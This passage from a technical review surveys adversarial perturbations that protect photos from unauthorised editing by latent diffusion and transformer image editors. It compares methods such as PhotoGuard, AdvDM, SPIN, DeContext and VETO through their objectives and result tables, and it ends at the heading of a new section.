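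## Controlled experiments on latent diffusion models

A latent diffusion editor runs its denoiser dozens of times, mixes in random noise and follows a text prompt that the image owner has never seen. The attacker can therefore measure the damage at more points than in an autoencoder or a GAN. *DCT-Shield* (2025) sorts earlier attacks by whether they optimise the latent, the denoiser's noise prediction, or both. A few attacks also differentiate through the sampling steps. Nearly all the experiments below are white-box.

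### The two PhotoGuard attacks

Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, proposed a cheap attack and an expensive one, together known as PhotoGuard. The cheap one works on the encoder E alone:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \big\|E(x+\delta)-z_{\text{targ}}\big\|_2^2 .$$

This is close to the latent attack that Kos and colleagues used on autoencoders, but with a deliberately uninformative target. The latent z_targ can come from a plain grey image, so the denoiser receives little usable information about the source image. PGD requires only the encoder's gradient, and the image's owner does not have to guess a prompt.

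The prompt still works, however. Salman and colleagues took a photograph of two men watching tennis and asked for "two men in a wedding". After the encoder attack, the model still drew two men in wedding suits, with artefacts that gave the picture away as manipulated. To suppress the prompt as well, their diffusion attack treats the whole editor as one function f and pulls its final output towards a target image:

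$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \big\|f(x+\delta)-x_{\text{targ}}\big\|_2^2 .$$

Backpropagating through the whole sampler requires keeping the activations of every denoiser run in memory, and a 40 GB graphics card could not hold them. Salman and colleagues therefore backpropagated through only a few steps, which was still enough to make the wedding suits disappear.

Both attacks were run on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a perturbation budget of 16/255, a step size of 2/255 and 200 iterations. The researchers made 60 edits and measured how closely the edit of each perturbed image matched the edit of the clean one. One of their measures was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images by the statistics of the activations they produce in a classifier and is 0 for identical sets.

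| Perturbation | PSNR | SSIM | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise of the same size | 19.21 | 0.75 | 82.57 |
| Encoder attack | 14.91 | 0.58 | 130.6 |
| Diffusion attack | 13.58 | 0.50 | 167.6 |

The encoder attack lowers PSNR by 4.3 decibels compared with random noise, and the diffusion attack lowers it by a further 1.3. The FID values are rough, since researchers normally compute FID on thousands of images.

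For each picture, Salman and colleagues first searched for a random seed that gave a realistic edit of the clean version, then reused that seed on the perturbed version. Sharing the seed makes it easier to attribute the difference to the perturbation, but it also favours the protection, because the seed was chosen to work on the clean picture. A real user would try several seeds on the protected picture and keep the best result. The paper reports no edit success rate, so the experiment shows that the edits changed a great deal but not how many a viewer would have rejected.

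Later measurements weaken the case for the diffusion attack. In *SPIN*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) timed both attacks on Stable Diffusion 3 with the same graphics card. The encoder attack took 8.4 seconds per image and the diffusion attack took 311 seconds. They also tested both on InstructPix2Pix, a latent diffusion model that follows written editing instructions. With the instruction used to compute the perturbation, the diffusion attack was slightly more disruptive, with a PSNR of 13.16 compared with 13.93 for the encoder attack. With five other instructions it was clearly less disruptive, at 16.76 compared with 14.37. On Stable Diffusion 3, the diffusion attack's advantage in LPIPS also disappeared when the instruction changed. The extra five minutes of computation therefore mostly help when the editor uses the instruction that the owner guessed.

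### Raising the denoising loss

The standard attack on a classifier raises its training loss. Yeh and colleagues had tried the counterpart for GANs, through the discriminator, and failed. A diffusion model has a more convenient training loss, its error in predicting the added noise. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, used it for a method called AdvDM, which they designed to protect paintings:

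$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{t,n}\Big[\big\|\hat n_\theta(z_t,t)-n\big\|_2^2\Big],\qquad z_t=a_t\,E(x+\delta)+b_t\,n .$$

Here n is Gaussian noise, t is a randomly chosen timestep, and n̂ is the denoiser's prediction of n. The fixed weights a_t and b_t set the proportions of picture and noise in the mixture.

Liang and colleagues instead aim to make the picture as improbable as possible under the model. They cannot compute that probability directly, so they maximize the training loss, which is an upper bound on its negative logarithm. Lowering this bound during training keeps the negative log-probability low, but raising it in an attack does not guarantee that the negative log-probability rises. The derivation is therefore a reason to try the loss, but the evidence that it works has to come from experiments.

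The algorithm estimates the expectation with one random sample per iteration:

1. Encode the current image, draw a timestep t and noise n, and form the noisy latent z_t.
2. Run the denoiser once and compute its squared error.
3. Backpropagate through the denoiser and encoder, and take a PGD step of 1/255 within a budget of 8/255.
4. Repeat with a new t and n, 40 times in all.

Because each iteration involves a single denoiser run, the memory needed does not depend on how many sampling steps the editor later takes.

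The main test used textual inversion, a way of imitating pictures without changing the model's weights. The user supplies a few pictures, and an optimiser searches for a new word's vector that makes prompts containing the word reproduce them. Liang and colleagues took 1,000 photographs each of cats, sheep and airplanes, learned one word from every five photographs, and generated 50 images from each word. For airplanes, the FID between the generated images and the photographs rose from 39.2 to 169.7 when the words were learned from perturbed photographs.

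In further tests on airplanes, they varied the budget. They reported FID and also precision, the share of generated images whose features lie close to those of real ones:

| Budget | FID | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 54.0 | 0.659 |
| 2/255 | 54.5 | 0.295 |
| 4/255 | 116.8 | 0.090 |
| 8/255 | 186.1 | 0.037 |
| 16/255 | 217.1 | 0.015 |

At 2/255, FID shows no sign of an effect from the perturbation, but precision falls by more than half. From 4/255 upwards, both measures show an effect.

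More iterations helped, with diminishing returns. Ten iterations took 1.8 seconds per image and gave an FID of 122.9, forty took 6.3 seconds and gave 186.1, and a thousand took almost three minutes and gave 211.9.

In an appendix, Liang and colleagues also computed perturbations that pushed the encoder's latent away from its original value and ignored the denoiser. These gave an FID of 175.3 and a precision of 0.023, so AdvDM was the stronger attack by FID and slightly weaker by precision. In the sample pictures, the encoder attack mostly added noise to the background, while AdvDM changed the shape and colour of the airplanes. A perturbation computed on an image classifier left FID almost unchanged but lowered precision from 0.547 to 0.306. *Mist* (Liang and Wu, 2023) later combined the encoder and denoiser losses into one.

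### Leaving out the denoiser's gradient

If an attack that ignores the denoiser does nearly as well, differentiating through the denoiser may be a waste of effort. Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation*, wrote out the gradient of the AdvDM loss and removed one factor:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,n}\Big[\lambda(t)\,(\hat n_\theta-n)\,\frac{\partial \hat n_\theta}{\partial z_t}\,\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x}\Big]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}_{t,n}\Big[\lambda(t)\,(\hat n_\theta-n)\,\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x}\Big].$$

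The missing factor is the denoiser's Jacobian, and omitting it is equivalent to replacing it with the identity matrix. The denoiser still runs forward to produce n̂, but backpropagation passes only through the encoder. This technique, called score distillation, comes from work on text-to-3D generation, where researchers had found this Jacobian unstable to compute at low noise levels.

Xue and colleagues report that the shortcut halves memory use and doubles the speed without weakening the protection. The gain depends on the model and the implementation. When Gu and colleagues timed both methods on Stable Diffusion 3, the shortcut took 10.7 seconds per image and AdvDM took 14.9.

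They also found that the attack works when it minimises the denoising loss instead of maximising it. The edits came out blurred, even though minimising the loss makes the noise easier to predict and so ought to help the model. The perturbations also looked more natural than those from maximisation, because they tended to follow edges in the image.

A little algebra suggests why. From a noisy latent, the denoiser's prediction implies an estimate of the clean latent,

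$$\hat z_0=\frac{z_t-b_t\,\hat n_\theta}{a_t},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \hat n_\theta-n=\frac{a_t}{b_t}\,\big(z_0-\hat z_0\big).$$

Without the Jacobian, the term that drives the attack is the difference between the actual latent z₀ and the denoiser's estimate of it. Maximising the loss pushes the latent away from the estimate, and minimising it pulls the latent closer. A denoiser trained on squared error learns to predict an average over all the clean latents that could have produced the noisy one. Fine detail varies among those latents and cancels in the average, so a latent close to the estimate has lost its detail, and the editor works from a smoothed version of the picture.

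A blurred edit does not necessarily protect anyone. Blur might spoil an imitation of a painting whose value lies in its brushwork, but a slightly blurred fake photograph can still deceive people.

### Encoder or denoiser

Xue and colleagues then argued that the encoder is the weak component even when the loss comes from the denoiser. They attacked drawings, paintings, landscapes and portraits with AdvDM, PhotoGuard and Mist, and found that the normalised change in the latent was up to ten times the normalised change in the pixels. They also encoded perturbed pictures and decoded them straight away, without using the denoiser. The results had the same blur, coloured patterns or traces of the target image as the finished edits.

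Neither observation rules out a vulnerable denoiser, because the encoder could distort the picture while the denoiser also fails. The third experiment therefore tests the denoiser alone. Xue and colleagues skipped the encoder and ran PGD directly on the latent, with a budget almost ten times the usual one for pixels. Judging by examples, they found that the noise predictions remained reasonable even under these conditions, which favored the attacker.

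If the encoder is the weak point, diffusion models without one should resist the same attacks. Pixel-space diffusion models have no encoder because they add and remove noise on the image itself. Xue and Chen (2024), in *Pixel is a Barrier*, attacked three latent and three pixel-space models with PGD on the denoising loss. The table gives the LPIPS distance of the edited images from their reference. This distance is above zero even without a perturbation because a normal edit also changes the image.

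| Model | Type | No perturbation | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | latent | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | latent | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| DiT | latent | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Guided Diffusion | pixel | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage I | pixel | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage II | pixel | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

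A perturbation of 4/255 affected every latent model more than a perturbation of 16/255 affected any pixel-space model. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the models also differ in size, resolution and training data. DiT and Guided Diffusion are the closest match, since both were trained on ImageNet, and the gap between them is still wide. The latent models' weakness does not seem to come from one denoiser design, since DiT uses a transformer and Stable Diffusion uses a convolutional network.

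Xue and Chen attribute the resistance of pixel-space models to the noise added during diffusion. The perturbation reaches the denoiser together with random noise, which the denoiser has learned to handle at every strength. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, a budget of 8/255 is a change of about 0.06, and the noise halfway through the process is many times larger. An encoder that first amplified the perturbation tenfold would make it comparable to the noise. Size cannot be the whole explanation, since a computed perturbation damages a classifier far more than random noise of the same size. The attacker also has to find a single perturbation that works across noise that nobody can predict, against a network trained entirely on noisy inputs.

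By contrast, *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* (2023) concludes that the denoising process is the most vulnerable part, particularly the ResNet blocks, which are the denoiser's convolutional layers. The disagreement may come from where each group placed the perturbation. A pixel perturbation passes through the encoder before it reaches the denoiser, so a large disturbance in the denoiser does not show which component amplified it. The direct attack on the latent is better evidence on this point, and it supports the conclusion of Xue and colleagues.

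An encoder loss is not always the best objective, even when the encoder is easy to fool. Gu and colleagues found that AdvDM changed Stable Diffusion 3's edits much more than PhotoGuard's encoder attack did (LPIPS of 0.54 versus 0.33), but changed InstructPix2Pix's edits less (0.44 versus 0.56). A denoiser that is hard to fool can still provide a useful gradient, because the gradient shows which changes to the latent will matter later. A more serious problem for image owners is that all of these methods exploit the encoder, which some generators do not have.

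### Attacking deterministic inversion

AdvDM assumes that the editor will add random noise to the latent. Many editing methods avoid this because random noise also destroys parts of the picture that the user wants to keep. They use DDIM, a sampling rule that adds no fresh randomness, and run it backwards from the source picture. This inversion finds a noisy latent from which the sampler would approximately regenerate the picture. The user then runs the sampler forwards from that latent with a new prompt.

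Hong, Son and colleagues (2025), in *DIA*, attacked the inversion itself. With I for the inversion and R for the sampler followed by the decoder, their two objectives are

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big\|I(E(x+\delta))-E(x+\delta)\big\|_2^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big\|R\big(I(E(x+\delta))\big)-(x+\delta)\big\|_2^2 .$$

The first, DIA-PT, makes inversion move the latent as far as possible from its starting point. The second, DIA-R, inverts the image, regenerates it and maximises the reconstruction error. It needs no noise target because the image itself is the reference.

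Both objectives run through a chain of denoiser calls, and Salman and colleagues ran out of memory backpropagating through such a chain. Hong and colleagues store only the latents between the steps. During backpropagation, they recompute one step at a time, multiply the incoming gradient by that step's Jacobian and pass the result to the step before. This takes extra computation but only 6 to 7 GB of memory. With 10 DDIM steps and 20 PGD iterations, DIA-PT takes about 40 seconds per image and DIA-R about 1 minute 50 seconds.

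They tested the attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the 700 images of PIE-Bench, an image-editing benchmark, and a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255 on a 0-to-1 scale. The user in these tests combines one inversion method with one editing method. Scores come from CLIP, a network that rates how well a picture matches a text, so a low score means that the edit missed its prompt. These are six of the nine combinations:

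| Inversion and editing method | Clean image | PhotoGuard | AdvDM | DIA-PT | DIA-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM, plain sampling | 25.7 | 24.6 | 24.5 | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| DDIM, MasaCtrl | 25.0 | 22.9 | 22.3 | 18.3 | 19.3 |
| Null-text, Prompt-to-Prompt | 25.6 | 24.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Negative-prompt, Prompt-to-Prompt | 25.5 | 21.7 | 19.0 | 17.5 | 15.1 |
| DDIM, Prompt-to-Prompt | 25.9 | 25.9 | 26.2 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
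| Direct, Prompt-to-Prompt | 25.8 | 26.0 | 26.3 | 26.1 | 26.3 |

In the first four rows, the DIA attacks do more damage than PhotoGuard and AdvDM, but with plain DDIM sampling an encoder attack called PID is stronger, reaching 21.2. In the last two rows, no protection lowers the score. Hong and colleagues explain that DDIM inversion with Prompt-to-Prompt follows the text so aggressively that it fails to preserve even a clean picture, which makes it a poor tool for a forger. Direct inversion is a bigger problem for the image's owner. It corrects the sampling path as it goes, and Hong and colleagues describe its edits as robust to all the protections tested.

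The user can also weaken the attack by editing in more steps, which takes longer. In a smaller test with plain DDIM, DIA-PT lowered the CLIP score by 4.9 points at 20 steps, 2.5 at 50 and 1.5 at 1,000. Smaller steps let the denoiser correct the path more often. The CLIP score is a blunt measure of protection, because a badly distorted picture of the right thing can still score high. Hong and colleagues therefore also measured damage to the background, which an edit should leave unchanged. Averaged over all nine combinations, the background's LPIPS distance was 0.09 for clean images, 0.26 for PhotoGuard, 0.28 for AdvDM, 0.29 for DIA-R and 0.34 for DIA-PT. By this measure, the newer attacks improve only modestly on the older ones.

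### Estimating the finished edit in one step

Gu and colleagues wanted a loss that reflects the finished edit, as PhotoGuard's diffusion attack does, but doesn't require running the whole sampler. Their method, SPIN, uses the clean-latent estimate from the score-distillation argument above. For a flow-based model, which predicts the direction v̂ from the clean latent to the noise, this estimate is z_t − t v̂.

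The method has the following steps:

1. Run the editor once, in full, on the clean picture with some instruction, and keep the final latent z_ref.
2. Encode the perturbed picture and run the first denoising step.
3. Take the second step four times from the same point, each time with different random noise.
4. Estimate the clean latent from each of the four results.
5. Change the pixels so as to increase the average distance between these estimates and z_ref, and repeat from step 2.

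With K for the number of branches, the objective is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(1-\frac{\langle \hat z_0^{(k)},\,z_{\text{ref}}\rangle}{\|\hat z_0^{(k)}\|_2\,\|z_{\text{ref}}\|_2}\right).$$

The branches are the "stochastic neighbourhood" in the method's full name. They represent paths that an edit might take, in the hope that a perturbation that disrupts four of them will also disrupt the path for an unknown instruction. The InstructPix2Pix sampler already adds noise at each step, but the Stable Diffusion 3 sampler does not, so Gu and colleagues add noise to it and correct the direction of travel. With an exact model and infinitely small steps, this correction prevents the added noise from changing the distribution of latents at each moment.

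The experiments branch early because the first steps determine the image's layout. Later branches gave more accurate estimates, but these varied less and stayed closer to the clean edit.

The perturbation budget was 8/255, with 20 steps of 1/255. The test set had 500 images, each paired with the instruction used to compute the perturbation and five unrelated instructions. Two vision-language models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-VL, classified an edit as a failure if it did not follow the instruction or was too damaged to use. A protection counted as successful only when both models classified the edit as a failure.

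| Share of edits judged to have failed | SD3, same instruction | SD3, new instructions | InstructPix2Pix, same instruction | InstructPix2Pix, new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, encoder | 58% | 67% | 83% | 82% |
| PhotoGuard, diffusion | 66% | 64% | 83% | 81% |
| Score distillation | 64% | 69% | 86% | 84% |
| AdvDM | 84% | 68% | 85% | 82% |
| SPIN | 90% | 85% | 94% | 91% |

SPIN leads in every column, but the published tables don't report how often the judges reject edits of unprotected pictures. That rate is needed to interpret these percentages because editors often fail on their own. Every method scores at least 81% on InstructPix2Pix, and the encoder attack on Stable Diffusion 3 scores higher with new instructions than with the original one, although the edits themselves changed less. Both patterns would make sense if many of these edits fail without any perturbation,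 so the lead over other methods is more trustworthy than the 90% figure.

The size of SPIN's lead over AdvDM also depends on the measure. With new instructions on Stable Diffusion 3, the lead grows from 6 to 17 percentage points according to the judges, but shrinks from 2.3 to 0.4 decibels in PSNR. The perturbation loses strength when the instruction changes, but the remaining damage may fall on parts of the picture that affect the judges' decisions.

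Most of the benefit comes from the one-step estimate rather than the neighbourhood. On Stable Diffusion 3, random noise gave a PSNR of 20.8 between the clean and perturbed edits. The estimate on a single deterministic path lowered this to 11.7, and using four random branches lowered it to 11.2. The branches helped more with new instructions on InstructPix2Pix, where going from one to four lowered PSNR from 15.5 to 14.1. Eight branches gave no consistent further gain and took nearly twice as long.

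### One forward pass per picture

SPIN takes 16 seconds per image on Stable Diffusion 3. That is practical for a person with a few portraits, but a website protecting a million uploads would need about 185 days on one graphics card. *DiffVax*, a method presented at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, replaces the separate optimisation for each picture with a trained network that takes a picture and outputs a perturbation in one forward pass. The training loss rewards perturbations that make edits fail and penalises visible ones.

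The trade-off is the same as for any learned shortcut to an optimisation problem. PGD optimises the perturbation for each picture, while the trained network applies what it learned from other pictures and may do worse on ones unlike those in its training set. The network is also trained against a particular editing model, so an owner who wants protection against a different one may have to wait for someone to train another network, whereas PGD needs only the new model's weights.

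### Changing the prompt instead of the picture

When a model generates an image from text alone, there is no source image to perturb, so the attacker has to change the prompt. Text is harder to search than pixels because characters are discrete and can't be adjusted in small steps along a gradient. The perturbation budget is therefore measured in characters.

Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, allowed themselves five extra characters. Stable Diffusion turns the prompt into a list of vectors with CLIP's text encoder, and the denoiser receives the prompt only in this form. They searched for a prompt s′, made by adding five characters to the original s, whose encoding is as unlike the original's as possible:

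$$\min_{s'}\ \cos\big(\tau(s),\,\tau(s')\big),$$

where τ is the text encoder and cos measures how closely two encodings point in the same direction. The search never runs the diffusion model, which is why they call it query-free. Five characters were enough to change the content of the generated images substantially. In a targeted version, they first identified the dimensions of the encoding that matter most for one object, and concentrated the attack on those. The object could then disappear from the picture while the rest stayed largely as it was.

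Like the encoder attack, this attack leaves the denoiser alone and corrupts what it receives, but through the prompt instead of the image. Five meaningless characters at the end of a prompt are far easier to spot than brightness changes of a few steps spread over a photograph. The attack is also no use to an image owner, because the unauthorised user writes the prompt.

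## Controlled experiments on transformer editors

Transformer editors such as FLUX.2, an open-weight model from Black Forest Labs, start from pure noise. At every sampling step, they process the tokens of the source picture, the instruction and the new picture in one sequence, so the new picture's tokens, called the canvas, can always draw on the source. A user can put a person from one photograph into a new scene without first fine-tuning the model on that person.

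### Attention as a place to attack

In each transformer block, token i gives every token j in the sequence a weight

$$A_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_l \exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt d)},$$

where the query q_i and the key k_j are vectors of length d that the block computes from the two tokens. Token i then receives a mixture of information from all the tokens in proportion to these weights. The weights add up to 1, so the more a canvas token draws on the source, the less it draws on the instruction and the rest of the canvas. The total weight that it gives to source tokens is its attention mass on the source. This mass depends on the source's pixels through a differentiable calculation, so an image owner can use PGD to change it.

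The source image can influence the edited image directly or through the text tokens. Ge, Gandikota and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation*, blocked each route in FLUX.2 and used a vision-language model to check what the edits lost. Blocking the direct route destroyed a person's identity in 76.7% of edits, but colour in only 13.4% and style in 16.4%. Blocking the route through the text destroyed colour in 86.2%, style in 97.3% and identity in 45.6%. The identity result is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that identity bypasses the text, although some of those edits may have failed without any blocking. An attack on direct attention between the two images therefore looks better suited to protecting faces than to protecting a painter's colours.

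### Lowering the attention mass

Shen, Cui and Yang (2025), in *DeContext as Defense*, first adapted AdvDM's approach to FLUX.1 Kontext, an earlier editor from the same company, by raising the model's training loss. The edits showed only mild blur and changed lighting, and the face stayed recognisable. They then manually set the canvas's attention to the source to zero, and the model generated a picture from the text alone.

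Their method, DeContext, looks for a perturbation with the same effect. It minimises the average attention mass,

$$r=\frac{1}{BH|C|}\sum_{b,h}\ \sum_{i\in C}\ \sum_{j\in S}A^{(b,h)}_{ij},$$

where C is the canvas and S the source. The average runs over B blocks and the H attention heads in each, which compute separate sets of weights in parallel. The owner has neither the future instruction nor the canvas that it will produce. DeContext therefore draws one of 60 stock instructions at each of 800 iterations and uses pure noise as the canvas. This is a fair approximation at the start of sampling, where Shen and colleagues found that the source has the most influence.

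FLUX.1 Kontext has 19 double-stream blocks, which process text and image tokens with separate weights, followed by 38 single-stream blocks, which use the same weights for both. Shen and colleagues attacked different sets of blocks and used a face-recognition network to measure the similarity between the source face and the output face. The similarity fell to 0.13 when they attacked the early single-stream blocks, but only to 0.52 when they attacked all the double-stream blocks.

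In tests on portraits of 50 celebrities with the prompt "a photo of this person", similarity was 0.79 without a perturbation, 0.68 with the training-loss attack and 0.12 with DeContext. The perturbation budget was 0.1, or about 13/255 if pixel values run from −1 to 1. A face detector still found a face in every DeContext output. These outputs were realistic portraits of somebody else, so the attack prevented impersonation but did not ruin the picture. On Step1X-Edit, another transformer editor, DeContext reduced similarity from 0.62 to 0.13.

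### Spreading the attention instead

VETO followed in 2026. Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026), in *VETO*, argue that a low attention mass can still be informative if it falls on the right part of the source. They maximise

$$H(A^{C\to S})+H(A^{S\to C}),\qquad H(A^{C\to S})=-\sum_{i\in C}\sum_{j\in S}A_{ij}\log A_{ij}.$$

The first term covers the attention that canvas tokens give to the source, and the second covers attention in the opposite direction. H is an unnormalised entropy, because the weights in the sum do not add up to 1. If a token's weights on the other image add up to m, and q is the same set of weights divided by m, its contribution is

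$$m\,H(q)-m\log m .$$

The contribution therefore depends on both the mass m and the spread H(q). Suppose that the source has only four tokens and that one canvas token gives them these weights:

| Weights on the four source tokens | Mass m | Spread H(q) | Unnormalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| 0.0925, 0.0025, 0.0025, 0.0025 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
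| 0.025, 0.025, 0.025, 0.025 | 0.1 | 1.39 | 0.37 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.39 | 0.92 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.39 | 1.29 |

In the first row, the canvas token takes nearly all its source information from one token, perhaps the one covering the eye it is about to draw. DeContext's objective favors the second row, where the mass on the source is a quarter as large but 92.5% of it still falls on that same token. VETO's objective favors the last row, where the canvas token relies heavily on the source but receives an even average of all four tokens, which carries little information about any one of them.

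The perturbation is computed as follows:

1. Encode the current protected picture and use the result as the source.
2. Mix the same encoding with Gaussian noise n to make a stand-in for the canvas, $c_t=(1-t)\,E(x+\delta)+t\,n$.
3. Run the transformer with an empty instruction and compute the entropy in the chosen blocks.
4. Average the gradients over ten values of t, and take a step of 2/255 within the budget.
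5. Repeat 100 times.

The noised source is closer to a half-finished edit than pure noise is. It also depends on the pixels, so the gradient has a second path back to them. By default, VETO uses only this second path and treats the source copy as fixed.

### Results on FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit

Grebe and colleagues built VetoBench, a benchmark of 300 editing tasks. A third are harmless, a third would defame the person shown, and a third add graphic violence. In each group, half the tasks change something within the existing scene and half move the subject to a new one. All the source pictures are synthetic.

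The experiments used FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit, a smaller editor that uses a vision-language model to expand the instruction into a detailed description of the source and the planned edit. They also included two older attacks, PhotoGuard's encoder attack and EditShield, re-optimised against each editor's own encoder. EditShield pushes the latent away from its original value. Re-optimising the attacks matters because *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) reports that perturbations computed on Stable Diffusion 1.5 work less well on transformer models.

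Grebe and colleagues ran each method at budgets of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 32, then picked the budget for each method that best balanced edit success and visible change. Gemini 3.5 Flash judged the edits and accepted one only if it followed the instruction, kept the subject's identity, and had no major defects or unrequested changes. Ten people also rated the outputs without being told which method had produced them.

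| Editor and protection | Budget | LPIPS of protected picture | Success within scene, model judge | Success in new scene, model judge | Success overall, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2, none | – | 0 | 78.7% | 83.3% | 89.0% |
| PhotoGuard | 12/255 | 0.23 | 18.0% | 6.0% | 9.3% |
| EditShield | 8/255 | 0.17 | 6.0% | 5.3% | 9.7% |
| DeContext | 32/255 | 0.22 | 20.7% | 42.0% | 44.3% |
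| VETO | 4/255 | 0.05 | 0.7% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| FIBO-Edit, none | – | 0 | 67.3% | 48.7% | 72.3% |
| PhotoGuard | 32/255 | 0.37 | 35.3% | 28.0% | 50.3% |
| EditShield | 32/255 | 0.53 | 10.7% | 24.7% | 33.7% |
| DeContext | 16/255 | 0.24 | 5.3% | 25.3% | 27.3% |
| VETO | 12/255 | 0.25 | 5.3% | 14.7% | 14.7% |

On FLUX.2, VETO cut overall edit success from 81% to 3.3%, as scored by the model judge, at an LPIPS of 0.054. Both encoder attacks also worked well, and EditShield was marginally better than VETO on new scenes, but they needed perturbations that were much more visible. When every method had a perturbation budget of 4/255, edit success was 48% with PhotoGuard, 25% with EditShield and 62% with DeContext.

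VETO was less effective on FIBO-Edit, even with three times the budget. Human judges still accepted a third of the harmless edits, though only 3% of the defamatory ones. Grebe and colleagues suggest that FIBO-Edit's written description of the source gives the model another way to recover details. On AnyEdit, an existing benchmark, fewer edits succeeded with DeContext than with VETO (9.0% compared with 13.3%), with slightly more visible change. On EditBench, another existing benchmark, the model judge rated the two about equal, but the human judges accepted 34.3% of edits with DeContext and 19.0% with VETO.

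Because a determined user would retry failed edits, one test on FLUX.2 used five random seeds per task. At least one edit succeeded in 7.3% of tasks with VETO and 51.7% with DeContext. On 40 real photographs, VETO reduced the edit success rate from 75% to 2.5%. The perturbations also remained effective on several variants of FLUX.2. However, the editor received all of these images unprocessed, and cropping, JPEG compression or purification removes most of the protection at a perturbation size of 4/255.

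The main comparison is somewhat unfair to DeContext, which ran for 100 iterations instead of the 800 that its designers used. In a smaller test on 30 FLUX.2 tasks at 12/255, increasing DeContext from 100 to 800 iterations lowered edit success from 46.7% to 13.3%. Edit success with VETO was still lower, at 6.7%, with a perturbation of only 4/255. On an 80 GB graphics card, 100 iterations of VETO took 70 seconds per picture, while 800 iterations of DeContext took over 22 minutes.

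The human ratings make it unlikely that the result comes from an idiosyncrasy of the model judge. Five people who rated the same 300 outputs agreed with one another 82.1% of the time, and Gemini agreed with their majority on 87.0%.

### Which parts of VETO matter

Grebe and colleagues changed one part of VETO at a time and repeated all 300 tasks. The table gives the change in edit success in percentage points, so a positive number means weaker protection.

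| Change to VETO | FLUX.2, 4/255 | FIBO-Edit, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise only the spread | +7.0 | +10.0 |
| Minimise the mass | +5.0 | +19.3 |
| Only canvas-to-source attention | +5.7 | +7.3 |
| Only source-to-canvas attention | +0.3 | +17.7 |
| Gradient through the source copy only | +18.7 | 0.0 |
| Gradient through both copies | +15.3 | −1.0 |
| Pure-noise canvas, gradient through the source copy | +14.0 | +2.3 |

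The choice of objective matters most on FIBO-Edit, which supports the argument about mass and spread, but the gradient path matters more on FLUX.2. There, replacing only VETO's entropy objective with DeContext's, which minimises the mass, makes the attack just 5 points worse overall and slightly better for new scenes. Using the gradient through both copies makes it 15 points worse, although this is the full gradient of the objective and should raise the entropy faster, at least over small steps. Entropy is therefore an imperfect predictor of whether an edit will fail, and VETO's success on FLUX.2 depends heavily on a choice of gradient path that the theory of spread attention does not explain.

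### Tests by another group

Grebe and colleagues designed VETO, built VetoBench and adapted the competing methods themselves. No independent test of VETO seems to have appeared yet. DeContext and PhotoGuard have had one, although it comes from a group with its own competing method. Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *Copying As Defense*, tested them at 12/255 on 20 face portraits and 30 full-body pictures, with 15 edits of each. The table gives the share of edits that a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, accepted as successful:

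| Protection | FLUX.1 Kontext, faces | FLUX.1 Kontext, full body | FIBO-Edit, faces | FIBO-Edit, full body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 81.6% | 80.0% | 81.8% |
| PhotoGuard | 78.0% | 81.8% | 82.3% | 81.3% |
| Training-loss attack | 52.0% | 44.2% | 52.7% | 47.6% |
| DeContext | 21.0% | 24.9% | 59.7% | 66.4% |
| Copying-as-Defense | 16.0% | 5.1% | 18.3% | 56.4% |

In this test, DeContext still works on FLUX.1 Kontext, but its effect on FIBO-Edit is much weaker than Grebe and colleagues found at the same budget. PhotoGuard does almost nothing on either editor, although at 12/255 it had stopped most edits on FLUX.2. The cause of these disagreements is unclear because the two groups used different pictures, instructions, judges, iteration counts and versions of FLUX. The results still show that a protection's ranking on one transformer editor does not reliably predict its ranking on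 another.

Abdel Magid and colleagues also argue that an attack should not lower the attention mass, because the canvas then depends more on the instruction, which the model can still follow. When they forced all of the canvas's attention onto the source in a few early blocks of FLUX.1 Kontext, the model reproduced the source instead of editing it. Their method therefore raises the mass towards 1 for every canvas token. With the same early double-stream blocks and budget, raising the mass reduced edit success on full-body pictures from 81.6% to 5.1%, while lowering it reduced success only to 80.7%. This comparison overstates the case against DeContext, because Shen and colleagues had already found that lowering the mass works poorly in double-stream blocks.

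Another objection is that DeContext averages over the whole picture, so the background can dominate. In one full-body picture, the face covered only 49 of the 1,024 source tokens. The results support this objection only weakly, because on FLUX.1 Kontext DeContext did only 4 points worse on full-body pictures than on faces.

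## Controlled experiments on models fine-tuned on perturbed images

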